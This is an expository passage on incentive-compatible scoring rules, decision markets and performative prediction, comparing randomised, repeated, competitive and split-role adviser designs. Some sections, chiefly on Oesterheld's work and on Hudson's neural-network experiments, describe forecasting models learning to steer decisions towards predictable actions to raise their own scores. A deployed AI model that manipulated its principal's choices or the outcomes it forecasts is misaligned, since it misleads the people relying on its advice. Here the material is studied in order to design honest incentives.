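Under a randomised scheme, the contract does not mention the firm's utility, and the adviser doesn't need to know what the firm wants. Hudson points out that paying an adviser according to utility requires the principal to write down her utility function, which is often hard, and that such payment can fail if the outcome changes what she values. No recommendation rule exists for a firm that ranks actions by median profit, but the firm can read the medians off the forecasts and choose for itself, as long as it leaves a small chance of taking each of the other actions.

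The firm can also avoid some bad actions if it already knows how they would turn out. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* states Chen and Kash's result for any set of tables the adviser might believe. Suppose everyone knows that Wait earns 5. The firm asks only about Launch, and only Launch needs a positive chance of being chosen after every report. The firm can launch for certain when the adviser rates Launch above 5, and launch 5% of the time when he does not. In the running example, this costs the firm nothing.

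### What randomising costs

The less often the firm takes the worse action, the larger the payments for it have to be. If the firm waits only 0.1% of the time, it loses 0.001 in expected profit but has to multiply the score for Wait by 1,000. The multiplier is larger still if an action would ruin the firm. If an action's expected profit is 1,000 below the best action's, the firm can take it only once in 20,000 decisions to keep the expected loss down to 0.05, so it has to multiply that action's score by 20,000.

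Large payments can also be negative. The Brier score falls to −1 when the adviser is certain of the wrong outcome, so under the simplest formula he could owe 20 after a forecast for Wait. A fixed fee of 20 would cover this, but adding 1 to the score before dividing costs the firm less. This raises his expected pay by 1 per action, to 3.52, and he never owes anything, although he may receive as much as 40. The firm can then scale all the payments down, but this weakens the incentive for accuracy in the same proportion.

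The harder problem is that the firm must commit to drawing lots, even though it would rather launch for certain after reading an honest report. If the adviser foresees this, he expects 0.52/0.95 ≈ 0.55 from an honest report and 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 from making Wait look better, so he again does better by recommending the predictable action. Chen and colleagues note that the firm need not fix its probabilities before it sees the report. The adviser only has to believe that the firm will give every action a positive probability and pay him according to the probabilities it actually uses.

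Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to taking sufficiently bad actions at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they act. An error in those probabilities can reward a dishonest report. Suppose the firm pays as if it took the less attractive action 5% of the time, but the adviser knows that it does so only 2.5% of the time. He expects to be paid about 1.03 if he is honest, but about 1.28 if he describes Launch as almost a fair coin toss between 0 and 10, with a mean just under 5. Hudson adds that when the adviser is a machine-learning model, very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

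The adviser is also indifferent about which action the firm takes, so a modest outside interest can sway him. He can lower Launch's reported mean from 6 to 5 by moving a probability of 0.1 from a profit of 10 to a profit of 0, and he expects to lose only 0.02. *Beyond Self-Resolution* notes that higher stakes can outweigh any limited interest in the decision. Higher stakes can deter lies of a given size, but when two actions are nearly tied, a very small lie is enough to reverse the decision.

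### Trying the chosen action twice

The Brier score favours Wait because even a perfect forecast of Launch has an expected score of only 0.52. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes subtracting a perfect forecast's expected score, which leaves only the loss from inaccuracy. The principal doesn't know that expected score, but she can estimate it if she sees several results of the same action. The paper proves that any unbiased estimate of the loss is sufficient, even from a small sample, and gives one for the Brier score with two outcomes.

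The same idea works with three profit levels. A perfect forecast has an expected Brier score of Σpᵢ², which is also the chance that two independent tries have the same outcome. So the firm can launch in two similar towns, pay the average Brier score of the two results, and deduct 1 if they match. The adviser then expects

2Σp̂ᵢpᵢ − Σp̂ᵢ² − Σpᵢ² = −Σ(p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)².

The expected payment for an honest forecast is zero for every action, however unpredictable its result. If the firm adds a tenth of the average profit, the adviser expects 0.6 from Launch and 0.5 from Wait, so he recommends Launch. If he misreports Launch as (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which has the right mean, he now loses 0.24 on average. The firm gets the best action and its full distribution without ever taking a worse action. The theorem that only the mean can be elicited does not apply here because it concerns payments based on a single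 result. Such a payment's expected value is linear in the adviser's beliefs, whereas the expected payment here depends on the chance that two results match, which is not linear in those beliefs.

The adviser must believe that the two results are independent. Suppose he thinks the product's quality will decide both launches, so their results are certain to match. He then expects 0.6 + 0.52 − 1 = 0.12 from Launch and still 0.5 from Wait, so he recommends Wait. The method therefore suits decisions a firm can repeat under separate conditions, not a single large choice.

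### A small bonus for accuracy

A firm that can neither randomise nor repeat can add a small accuracy bonus to the adviser's share of the profit. Leaving aside the size of the share, suppose it pays y + wS, where y is the profit, S is the Brier score and w is the weight of the bonus. An honest forecast with mean m has an expected payment of

m + wΣpᵢ².

With m̄ possible outcomes, the sum of the squared probabilities is smallest, at 1/m̄, when all outcomes are equally likely, and largest, at 1, when one is certain. The bonus can therefore favour one action over another by at most w(1 − 1/m̄), so the mean of the action the adviser recommends is at most this far below the best action's mean. Whatever he recommends, he reports its full distribution, because any false forecast lowers his expected payment by w times the sum of the squared errors.

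In the running example, the adviser expects a payment of 6 + 0.52w if he recommends Launch and 5 + w if he recommends Wait. He switches to Wait only if 0.48w is greater than 1, so w must be above about 2.08. With three profit levels and a weight of 0.15, the limit on the firm's loss is 0.1, the same as for the firm that ignored small differences in profit. The loss comes very close to this limit if, for example, Launch is almost equally likely to earn 0, 5 or 10 and has a mean of 5.099.

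The bound stays below w for any number of outcomes. With the logarithmic score, it is w log m̄, which grows with the number of outcomes. The logarithmic score still limits the bias, even though its payments are unbounded.

A small weight also gives the adviser little reason to be accurate. Suppose the firm wants him to lose 0.01 if he falsely reports (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) for Launch, and will accept a bias of at most 0.1. With w = 0.15, it has to scale the contract so that he gets about 28% of the profit, and it expects to pay him about 1.69. If it instead randomised, with a 5% chance of waiting, the same penalty would cost it about 0.06 in pay and 0.05 in lost profit. The bonus is cheaper only if the firm can charge the adviser for his share, or can accept a larger bias or a weaker incentive.

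The bias disappears if the firm knows that its options differ enough in expected utility. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves this for utilities and scores between 0 and 1. If the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ, adding Δ times a strictly proper score to the utility makes the adviser reveal the best action and its distribution. The paper suggests that one might assume such a gap for a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. The argument still works if only the best action is more than Δ ahead of the others, but a firm that doesn't know what its options are worth will seldom be sure of that either.

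### Choosing which outcomes to ask about

All these methods assume that the firm has already listed the outcomes. If the list is too coarse, even a perfect forecast can mislead it. In an example by Hudson and colleagues, a principal chooses between old and new software, and there are four possible results:

| Result | Utility | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
|---|---|---|---|
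| Exceeds target | 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Meets target | 9 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Minor failure | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Major failure | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The old software has an expected utility of 7.60 and the new software 7.45. If the principal merges the two good results and gives the pair their average utility, she still prefers the old software. If she also merges the two failures, the expected utilities become 7.40 for the old software and 7.75 for the new, so she switches.

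The decision maker might want the adviser to choose the simplest list that leads to the right decision. Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can give a single adviser a strict incentive to do this for every belief and decision rule. When no further detail would change her decision, the right list can have a single entry, and that list must earn the best score. But the adviser can then submit the same list when it leaves out something important, and she cannot tell the two cases apart.

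### When the forecast itself changes the outcome

So far the report could affect the outcome only by changing the action. A published forecast can also affect it directly. If a newspaper announces that a bank run is likely, its readers may withdraw their money and cause one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study this problem with one forecaster. If he announces a chance p, the true chance becomes f(p). His forecast is honest if it is still correct after he announces it, which means f(p) = p.

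In their bank example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all have this property. Under the Brier rule, the forecaster expects a score of 0.82 from announcing 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.52 from announcing 0.6. He expects more, 0.89, from announcing that a run is certain, which makes the true chance about 0.95. So the rule rewards him both for making the outcome predictable and for a forecast that is slightly false.

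One can work out the size of the error from his expected payment, G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p). If his best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression is zero there, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

The error in the adviser's forecast is the strength of his influence, f′, times the ratio of the slope of G to its curvature, which is p − 0.5 for the Brier score. Suppose the only honest forecast is 0.6 and each extra point in the forecast raises the true chance by 0.4 points. The adviser then does best to announce 0.8, which raises the true chance to 0.68.

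Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is the normal case. If one draws the influence f at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-paid forecast is almost never honest, unless it is at the edge of the range. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already found that strictly proper scores can reward manipulation in a model with two outcomes, and constructed a simple class of scores that don't reward it in that model.

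With two outcomes, the principal can make the error as small as she likes if she knows an upper limit on the strength of the influence. She needs a curve whose slope is small compared with its curvature. For G(p) = e^(Kp), the slope divided by the curvature is 1/K everywhere. If the influence is at most 0.4 and K is 40, the error is at most 0.01. Because this curve rises, the forecaster also prefers honest forecasts with a higher p. If p is the chance that the bank survives, he will announce about 0.91, close to the best of the three honest forecasts.

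However, the stakes become very uneven. With K = 40, a small error near two-thirds costs the forecaster almost 800 times as much as the same error near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a guarantee is uneven in this way, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They consider it unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars in one part of the range and a few cents in another.

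With three outcomes, even uneven stakes don't help. For any given strength of influence, there is an error that no proper score can rule out. This is because of the shape of the contours of G, the curves in the triangle of forecasts along which honest reports earn the same. A forecaster who moves his report slightly along a contour loses little unless the contour bends sharply, and a contour around a sizeable part of the triangle cannot bend sharply everywhere. The proof uses a stretch where the contour bends gently and constructs an influence under which moving the report along that stretch pushes the true distribution towards a higher G. The forecaster gains more from this push than he loses through inaccuracy.

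The error is the straight-line distance between the forecast and the true distribution. When the influence is weak, the proof guarantees only that the error is at least about 1.3% of the influence's strength, so the theorem does not show that the error must be large. The known upper limit for the quadratic score with three outcomes is about 82%. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and the quadratic score, the average error was 0.10, and a quarter of the cases had errors above about 0.14.

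A forecaster who ignores his own influence does not have this problem. If he takes the true distribution as given and adjusts his forecast to match it, any forecast he settles on will be honest. Oesterheld and colleagues describe ways of training a predictive model that can lead to this result. A paid adviser who understands his influence has no reason to behave this way.

When the adviser's report affects the outcome, the principal can often restore the earlier setting by asking for a separate forecast for each response to the report. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives an epidemic as an example. Suppose there will be many infections without social distancing and few with it, and the authorities impose distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above one-half. No single forecast can then be correct,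 but the adviser can correctly forecast the infections with and without distancing. If his report affects the outcome only through the response, these forecasts stay true whatever he announces. An ordinary proper score still lets him gain by steering the authorities towards the more predictable response, so they need a decision scoring rule or one of the methods above.

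## Using several advisers

A firm that consults several people wants to combine what they know without paying twice for the same information. Hanson's market scoring rule achieves this for ordinary forecasts. The firm posts an opening forecast, and any trader can replace the current forecast with his own. He later receives his forecast's score minus the score of the one he replaced, so he earns nothing by repeating the current forecast and expects a gain from improving it. The intermediate scores cancel in the total, so the firm pays only the final forecast's score minus the opening forecast's score, however many people trade.

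Hanson's decision market runs one such market for each action. The firm takes the action with the best final forecast and cancels all trades on the others. A score that works for a single adviser can fail here because each trader is paid the score of his forecast minus the score of the forecast he replaced. A single adviser who honestly reports a chance of success q expects G(q), which is higher for better actions. A trader who moves the forecast from q₀ to q expects G(q) minus the expected score of q₀, and this difference measures only how wrong the old forecast was. He therefore wants the firm to take the action whose forecast he can correct the most, even if that action is worse.

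### Prices that nobody corrects

Othman and Sandholm give an example with two actions, here Launch and Wait. Launch has a 0.8 chance of success, and its current forecast, or price, is also 0.8. Wait has a 0.75 chance but a price of only 0.2. If a trader who knows this raises the price of Wait to 0.75, the firm launches and cancels his trade. If he raises it to just above 0.8, the firm waits. Under the score ry − r²/2, where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, he then expects

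½(0.75 − 0.2)² − ½(0.75 − 0.8)² = 0.15.

Later traders have no reason to undo this. If a trader lowers the price of Wait to its true value, the firm launches and his trade is cancelled. If the price is well above 0.8, he can earn a little by lowering it towards 0.8, but he stops before the point where the firm would decide to launch.

Chen and colleagues describe a lie in the other direction. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, and the market gives solar a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If he reports this truthfully, the company chooses wind, and he earns nothing because he did not change the forecast for wind. If he reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company still chooses solar, and under the Brier score he expects to earn 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9 for correcting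 the forecast for solar.

This second lie works only if he trades last. Otherwise, another trader could raise the price of wind from 0 back to 2/5, which would make the company choose wind and earn that other trader 0.32. An inflated price for the worse action is more dangerous because it can remain however much trading follows.

Othman and Sandholm show in Theorem 8 that no scoring rule makes honesty always the best policy in such a market if the principal uses MAX. Suppose the price of Wait stays at 0.2 while its true chance moves closer to 0.8. The penalty for overshooting shrinks towards zero, but the reward for correcting the low price does not. Under any rule with continuous payments, exaggerating therefore earns the adviser more than honesty when the two actions' chances are close enough.

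Some pricing rules limit the damage from exaggeration. One is the exponential curve G(p) = e^(Kp), which penalizes errors more at higher prices. Overshooting then costs the trader more than he earns from the correction, unless the two actions' chances of success differ by less than 1/K. With K = 20, exaggeration is no longer profitable in the example, and it can never lower the firm's chance of success by more than 0.05. But an error near 0.8 then costs about 160,000 times as much as the same error near 0.2, which leaves traders with almost no reason to correct low prices. The curve also doesn't stop the last trader from understating the better action's chance of success.

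### What every truthful mechanism has in common

A market is only one way to consult several advisers. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider any procedure, or mechanism, that ends with an action and payments, including votes, sealed reports and rounds of trading. Each adviser has some private evidence, and everyone shares prior beliefs about how the evidence relates to the outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a mechanism truthful if it has a Nash equilibrium in which the principal always takes the best action given all the evidence combined. In a Nash equilibrium, no one can gain by changing only their own strategy.

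In one of their examples of such a mechanism, each adviser reports his evidence and a plan, which names an action for everything the others might report. He also reports his probabilities for the others' evidence and the mean utility he expects in each case. The principal looks up the action each plan names for what the others actually reported, takes the action that most of the plans name, and pays each adviser by a proper decision scoring rule. For each adviser, the others' reports serve the same purpose as the sales trial did for a single adviser. If the others are honest, he does best to be honest too.

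Theorem 6.1 shows that the principal has little choice about how to pay an adviser whose information could overturn whatever the others have reported. In any truthful mechanism, that adviser's equilibrium payment is a proper decision scoring rule. The exact condition is that his evidence can imply any probabilities for the others' evidence and any outcome distribution for every action.

Suppose an adviser believes that Launch is best but considers advising the firm to wait and giving a false forecast for Wait. Under the theorem's condition, there is other evidence he might have held that would make this advice honest. If he plays the game as if he held that evidence, the firm will wait, but he cannot gain because the mechanism is in equilibrium. The same holds for every false recommendation and forecast, so the payment is a proper decision scoring rule.

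The limits for one adviser therefore also apply to several. The principal can give each adviser a strict incentive to be honest about the best action, its mean utility and the others' evidence, but not about the rest of the outcome distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that the condition is extreme, since real advisers can usually rule out some absurd reports, but they consider it a useful model.

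### Nobody may bet on failure

A proper decision scoring rule never gives an adviser a negative number of shares, so under the theorem no adviser may profit when the project goes badly. This rules out short selling, in which a trader sells shares he does not own and later pays the buyer what they turn out to be worth.

Suppose an adviser expects a profit of 6 from Launch and 5 from Wait, and the market values the whole firm at 8. He thinks this is too high, so he sells 1% of the firm short for 0.08. He expects to owe 0.06 and keep 0.02 if the firm launches, but to owe 0.05 and keep 0.03 if he can persuade it to wait. His forecast is right and his trade would help correct the price, but the trade also makes him prefer Wait, the worse action for the firm.

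Short sellers help bring down inflated prices in ordinary markets, but a market that guides a decision cannot rely on them to do this unless the principal randomises her choice.

### Pay cannot follow the change in the principal's mind

In a prediction market, a trader who moves the price a long way towards the truth expects to earn a lot. The firm might like to reward its advisers in the same way, but the theorem does not allow it. Suppose adviser A has reported means of 6 for Launch and 5 for Wait. The firm then asks adviser B, who may know more, and sells him shares on the schedule q(r) = r/100:

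| What B's information implies | Best action | Gain to the firm | B's expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch 6, Wait 5 (nothing new) | Launch | 0 | 0.18 |
| Launch 2, Wait 6 | Wait | 4 | 0.18 |
| Launch 3, Wait 5 | Wait | 2 | 0.125 |

In the first two rows the best action has a mean of 6, so B must earn the same in both, although only the report in the second row is worth anything to the firm. In the third row B saves the firm from a poor launch but earns less than he would for agreeing with A.

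The firm could charge B a fee of 0.18, which is what A's forecast would have earned. B would then expect to earn nothing for agreeing, but he would also earn nothing on average in the second case and lose 0.055 on average in the third. If he could withdraw, he would not report the bad news.

Oesterheld and Conitzer see only one solution, which is to base the reward on what the adviser's information is expected to be worth before anyone knows its content. Suppose B is about to learn whether the mean of Launch is really 9 or 3, with equal chances. The firm expects 6 without him and ½ × 9 + ½ × 5 = 7 with him, so his information is worth 1 on average. The firm can set his stake or a fixed fee in proportion to this amount, whatever he reports. An adviser whose information is worth nothing could get no stake. He would then have no strict reason to be honest, but the firm would lose nothing.

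### One adviser to recommend and another to forecast

The theorem does not restrict the pay of an adviser who cannot affect the decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example with two experts. Half the time, the first expert learns which action is best, and otherwise he learns nothing. The second knows the outcome distribution of every action. If the first expert makes a recommendation, the principal follows it, pays him in proportion to her utility, and pays the second expert the Brier score for his forecast of that action's outcome. If the first expert makes no recommendation, she follows the second expert's advice and pays the second expert by a proper decision scoring rule.

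The Brier score does no harm in the first case because the second expert cannot overrule the first. The first expert should get his share of the utility even when he makes no recommendation. Otherwise, if utilities are positive, he would do better to guess than to admit he knows nothing.

A firm can split the roles this way every time. Adviser A recommends an action and receives a tenth of the profit. He expects to earn 0.6 from Launch and 0.5 from Wait, so he recommends Launch. Adviser B then forecasts the full distribution for the recommended action, and the firm pays him the Brier score. B would earn more if the firm waited, but he cannot affect the choice, so he reports (0.4, 0, 0.6) for Launch. The firm gets the action A thinks is best and an honest distribution from B, without randomising. The two advisers need not have the same information or beliefs.

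The firm must not change its decision after reading B's forecast, even if B reports that Launch will probably fail. If B knew that such a forecast would make the firm wait, he could be certain of earning 1 by giving it. Likewise, if A read B's forecasts for both actions before choosing, B would have a reason to mislead him. The firm therefore can't act on anything B knows that would have changed the recommendation.

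A and B could also collude. B expects 0.48 more if the firm waits and A expects only 0.1 less, so a side payment of 0.2 from B to A would leave both better off. Cutting B's Brier score to a tenth of its size would remove the incentive to collude in this example, but the incentive would remain if the two actions had nearly equal means.

### Rival forecasters

Hudson has the advisers compete at the same task. Each forecasts the full outcome distribution of every action. The firm takes one action and pays each adviser his score for that action minus the average score of his rivals, and it may add a constant. Apart from the constant, the payments add up to zero. An action with a predictable outcome raises everyone's score equally, so nobody gains by steering the firm towards it.

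If the forecasts disagree, the firm uses the one it likes best for each action and then picks the best action. Hudson calls this the optimistic-max rule. He assumes that every adviser knows the true distributions. With two advisers, the Brier score and an honest B, adviser A has these prospects:

| A's report | Firm's action | A's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Launch | 0 |
| Launch understated as (0.7, 0, 0.3), a mean of 3 | Launch | −0.18 |
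| Wait overstated as (0.3, 0, 0.7), a mean of 7 | Wait | −1.58 |

In the second row, the firm believes B's better forecast for Launch and tests A's false one. In the third, the firm takes the action A promoted, and A is paid less because he exaggerated.

Hudson proves that with two or more advisers, the firm takes its preferred action in every equilibrium and every adviser forecasts that action correctly. An honest adviser's expected payment is never negative, because no rival's forecast has a higher expected score than the truth. Since the payments add up to zero, each adviser's expected payment in equilibrium is exactly zero. If one adviser overstated a bad action or understated the best one, a rival could earn a positive amount by reporting the truth about that action. The optimistic rule makes this possible, because one honest forecast is enough to get the firm to take an action that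 the others have understated, and an honest forecast of an overstated action does not stop the firm from taking it.

If the firm does not want to ignore the less favourable forecasts, it can average the forecasts of two advisers, provided it ranks distributions by expected utility or in a similarly consistent way. If A understates the mean for Launch as 3 and B says 6, the average is 4.5, and the firm would wait. B can respond by claiming that Wait will earn nothing, which lowers the average for Wait to 2.5. The firm then launches, never tests B's claim about Wait, and pays B 0.18 for the better forecast of Launch. With three or more advisers, one may be unable to outweigh the rest, so this result holds only if groups of advisers can coordinate or the firm sometimes leaves one adviser out of the average at random.

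Advisers have no strict incentive to be accurate about actions the firm rejects, but very large errors cannot persist in equilibrium. For example, if A reported that Wait was equally likely to yield 0 or 10, B could report a 0.79 chance of 5 and a 0.21 chance of 10. The mean of 6.05 would make the firm wait, and B would expect to win 1.41. Hudson also describes a rule that gives advisers a strict incentive to be accurate about every action. Under this rule, if the forecasts differ on any action, the firm takes an action on which they differ. But even the slightest honest error would then make the firm choose an action for reasons unrelated to its value.

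A more practical option is to randomise among the actions that the firm would be willing to take if it knew the truth. Competition then gives advisers a strict incentive to forecast all of these actions accurately. Unlike the randomised scheme for one adviser, this option never requires the firm to risk a disastrous action. The firm can also ask for forecasts about two halves of the list, keep the better half and repeat, rather than compare every action separately. This takes about ten rounds for a thousand actions.

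### When the rivals know different things

Hudson's design avoids Theorem 6.1 because its advisers share the same knowledge. If they all know the true distributions, no adviser has information that can overturn what the others report.

Suppose instead that both advisers know the distribution for Launch, but only B knows that Wait will earn exactly 5. A believes that Wait is a coin toss between 0 and 10. B can use the same forecast as before, with a mean of 6.05, to make the firm wait, and again expects to win 1.41. When the advisers shared their information, the threat of this move kept A honest. Now B profits by misleading the firm, as did the trader who pushed up the price of the worse action.

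Hudson calls this assumption the main theoretical gap, and his experiments only begin to test it. He trained neural networks to forecast eight outcomes for each of eight actions in randomly generated situations, and allowed the training to make use of a forecast's effect on the decision. Networks trained in the usual way became more accurate about the chosen action because their forecasts shifted the choice towards predictable actions. Their accuracy over all actions improved early on but then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's utility stopped rising. Under zero-sum training, both accuracy and utility kept improving.

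In a second experiment, zero-sum training also removed manipulation that networks had already learned. It worked faster when the two competing forecasts differed slightly than when they were identical. Hudson produced these differences by randomly switching off parts of a single network. Such differences resemble noise more than the separate knowledge of two experts, so the experiment does not cover a case like B's.

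### Is competition better than splitting the roles?

If the advisers share the same information, splitting the roles also gives the firm the best action and the full distribution of its outcomes, and does so more simply. Hudson proves that any symmetric mechanism with these incentives, meaning one that treats all advisers alike, must be zero-sum. Splitting the roles treats advisers differently, so this result does not apply to it.

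The first argument for having advisers compete is Hudson's objection that paying by utility requires the principal to write down her utility function. Under joint scoring, the payments depend only on accuracy. The principal reads the forecasts and decides for herself, so she may notice a consequence that a written utility function would have left out.

However, a principal who pays a recommender a share of her utility does not need a complete utility function. She only has to value the outcome that occurs, after it has occurred. To choose between forecasts, she has to weigh many outcomes that will never happen, and for realistic decisions these distributions can be enormous. A recommender's contract can also leave the choice to her. She can ask him for a distribution for each action, choose an action herself, and pay him by a decision scoring rule for the mean utility of that action. She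 can therefore read forecasts before deciding whether she uses a single recommender or competing advisers.

Competition has a clear advantage for principals with unusual preferences. No payment can make a single adviser reliably recommend the action with the highest median profit, so splitting the roles does not help a firm that wants this. Competing forecasters can help such a firm, because the optimistic rule requires only that the firm can rank all distributions consistently. Competing advisers also cannot jointly gain from collusion, because their total pay is fixed, but for the same reason lying together does not reduce that total.

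A firm that maximises expected profit doesn't need the extra generality. If its advisers know different things, splitting the roles is safer, because each adviser stays honest whatever the other believes. Neither design combines the advisers' knowledge as a market is meant to.

### Markets that randomise

As with a single adviser, the principal can restore a market's incentives by randomising her choice and scaling up the scores for less likely actions. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a market with strict incentives must give every action some chance of being chosen. The payments for an action grow as it becomes less likely, so her budget limits how much probability she can put on the best one.

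These incentives apply to one trade at a time. Even in an ordinary prediction market, someone who trades repeatedly may mislead other traders and later profit from correcting them.

People who trade in real markets are used to buying securities rather than submitting forecasts for a score. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, design a decision market that uses securities. Each security names an action and an outcome. It pays 1/φ if the firm takes that action and the outcome follows, where φ is the probability with which the firm chose the action. Otherwise it pays nothing. They prove that this payout gives traders the same expected profit as the scoring-rule market.

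The actual payments differ, however. In the scoring-rule market, a trader neither gains nor loses on an action the firm does not take. In the securities market he loses what he paid. In one of their examples, success and failure start at even odds for both actions, and a trader moves the chance of success to 0.88 for the first action and 0.27 for the second. If the firm takes the second action 5% of the time, their formulas for the logarithmic score give:

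| | Trader's largest loss | Firm's largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring-rule market | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| Securities market | 2.1 | 17.9 |

The trader pays for his securities in advance and can never owe more, so nobody has to check his credit. The firm bears the risk instead, and it cannot predict how large that risk will be because traders may buy any number of securities. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on some of it by selling short one security for every outcome of an action, which doesn't change the forecasts. Short selling is safe here because the scaled payouts make a risk-neutral trader indifferent to which action the firm is likely to take.

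*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) uses learning programs as traders, each with its own information. They face a repeated decision in which only the chosen action's result is visible. The simulations reward accurate reports with strictly proper decision scores, and the programs learn from these rewards.

### Advice in words, scored by others

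Recent work extends paid advice from numbers to written reports. *Beyond Self-Resolution* surveys several such designs, including the 2026 evidence markets by Hossain and colleagues, in which traders support their beliefs with evidence. The paper concentrates on the risk that an adviser's own report influences whoever judges whether the recommendation turned out well, a problem that written advice makes worse.

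The paper works out how much influence a mechanism can tolerate. Suppose payments lie between 0 and 1, and an honest report would earn at least 0.05 more than any lie if the judgement were independent. If the adviser's report and any bias in the judge can shift the probabilities of the possible verdicts by at most ε, honesty remains best as long as 2ε is below 0.05. An adviser's outside interest in the decision reduces the same margin. Larger payments can outweigh such an interest, but they do not help when the adviser can sway the judge, because they raise the reward for swaying him just as much.

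With many advisers, the reward for honesty also depends on what the principal compares each report with. Suppose she bases everyone's pay on the group's shared decision record. When many advisers hold overlapping information, one report hardly changes that record, and in the paper's model the reward for honesty shrinks exponentially as the overlap grows. If she instead scores each adviser against a verdict that leaves out his own report, the reward stays constant without her having to raise the stakes.
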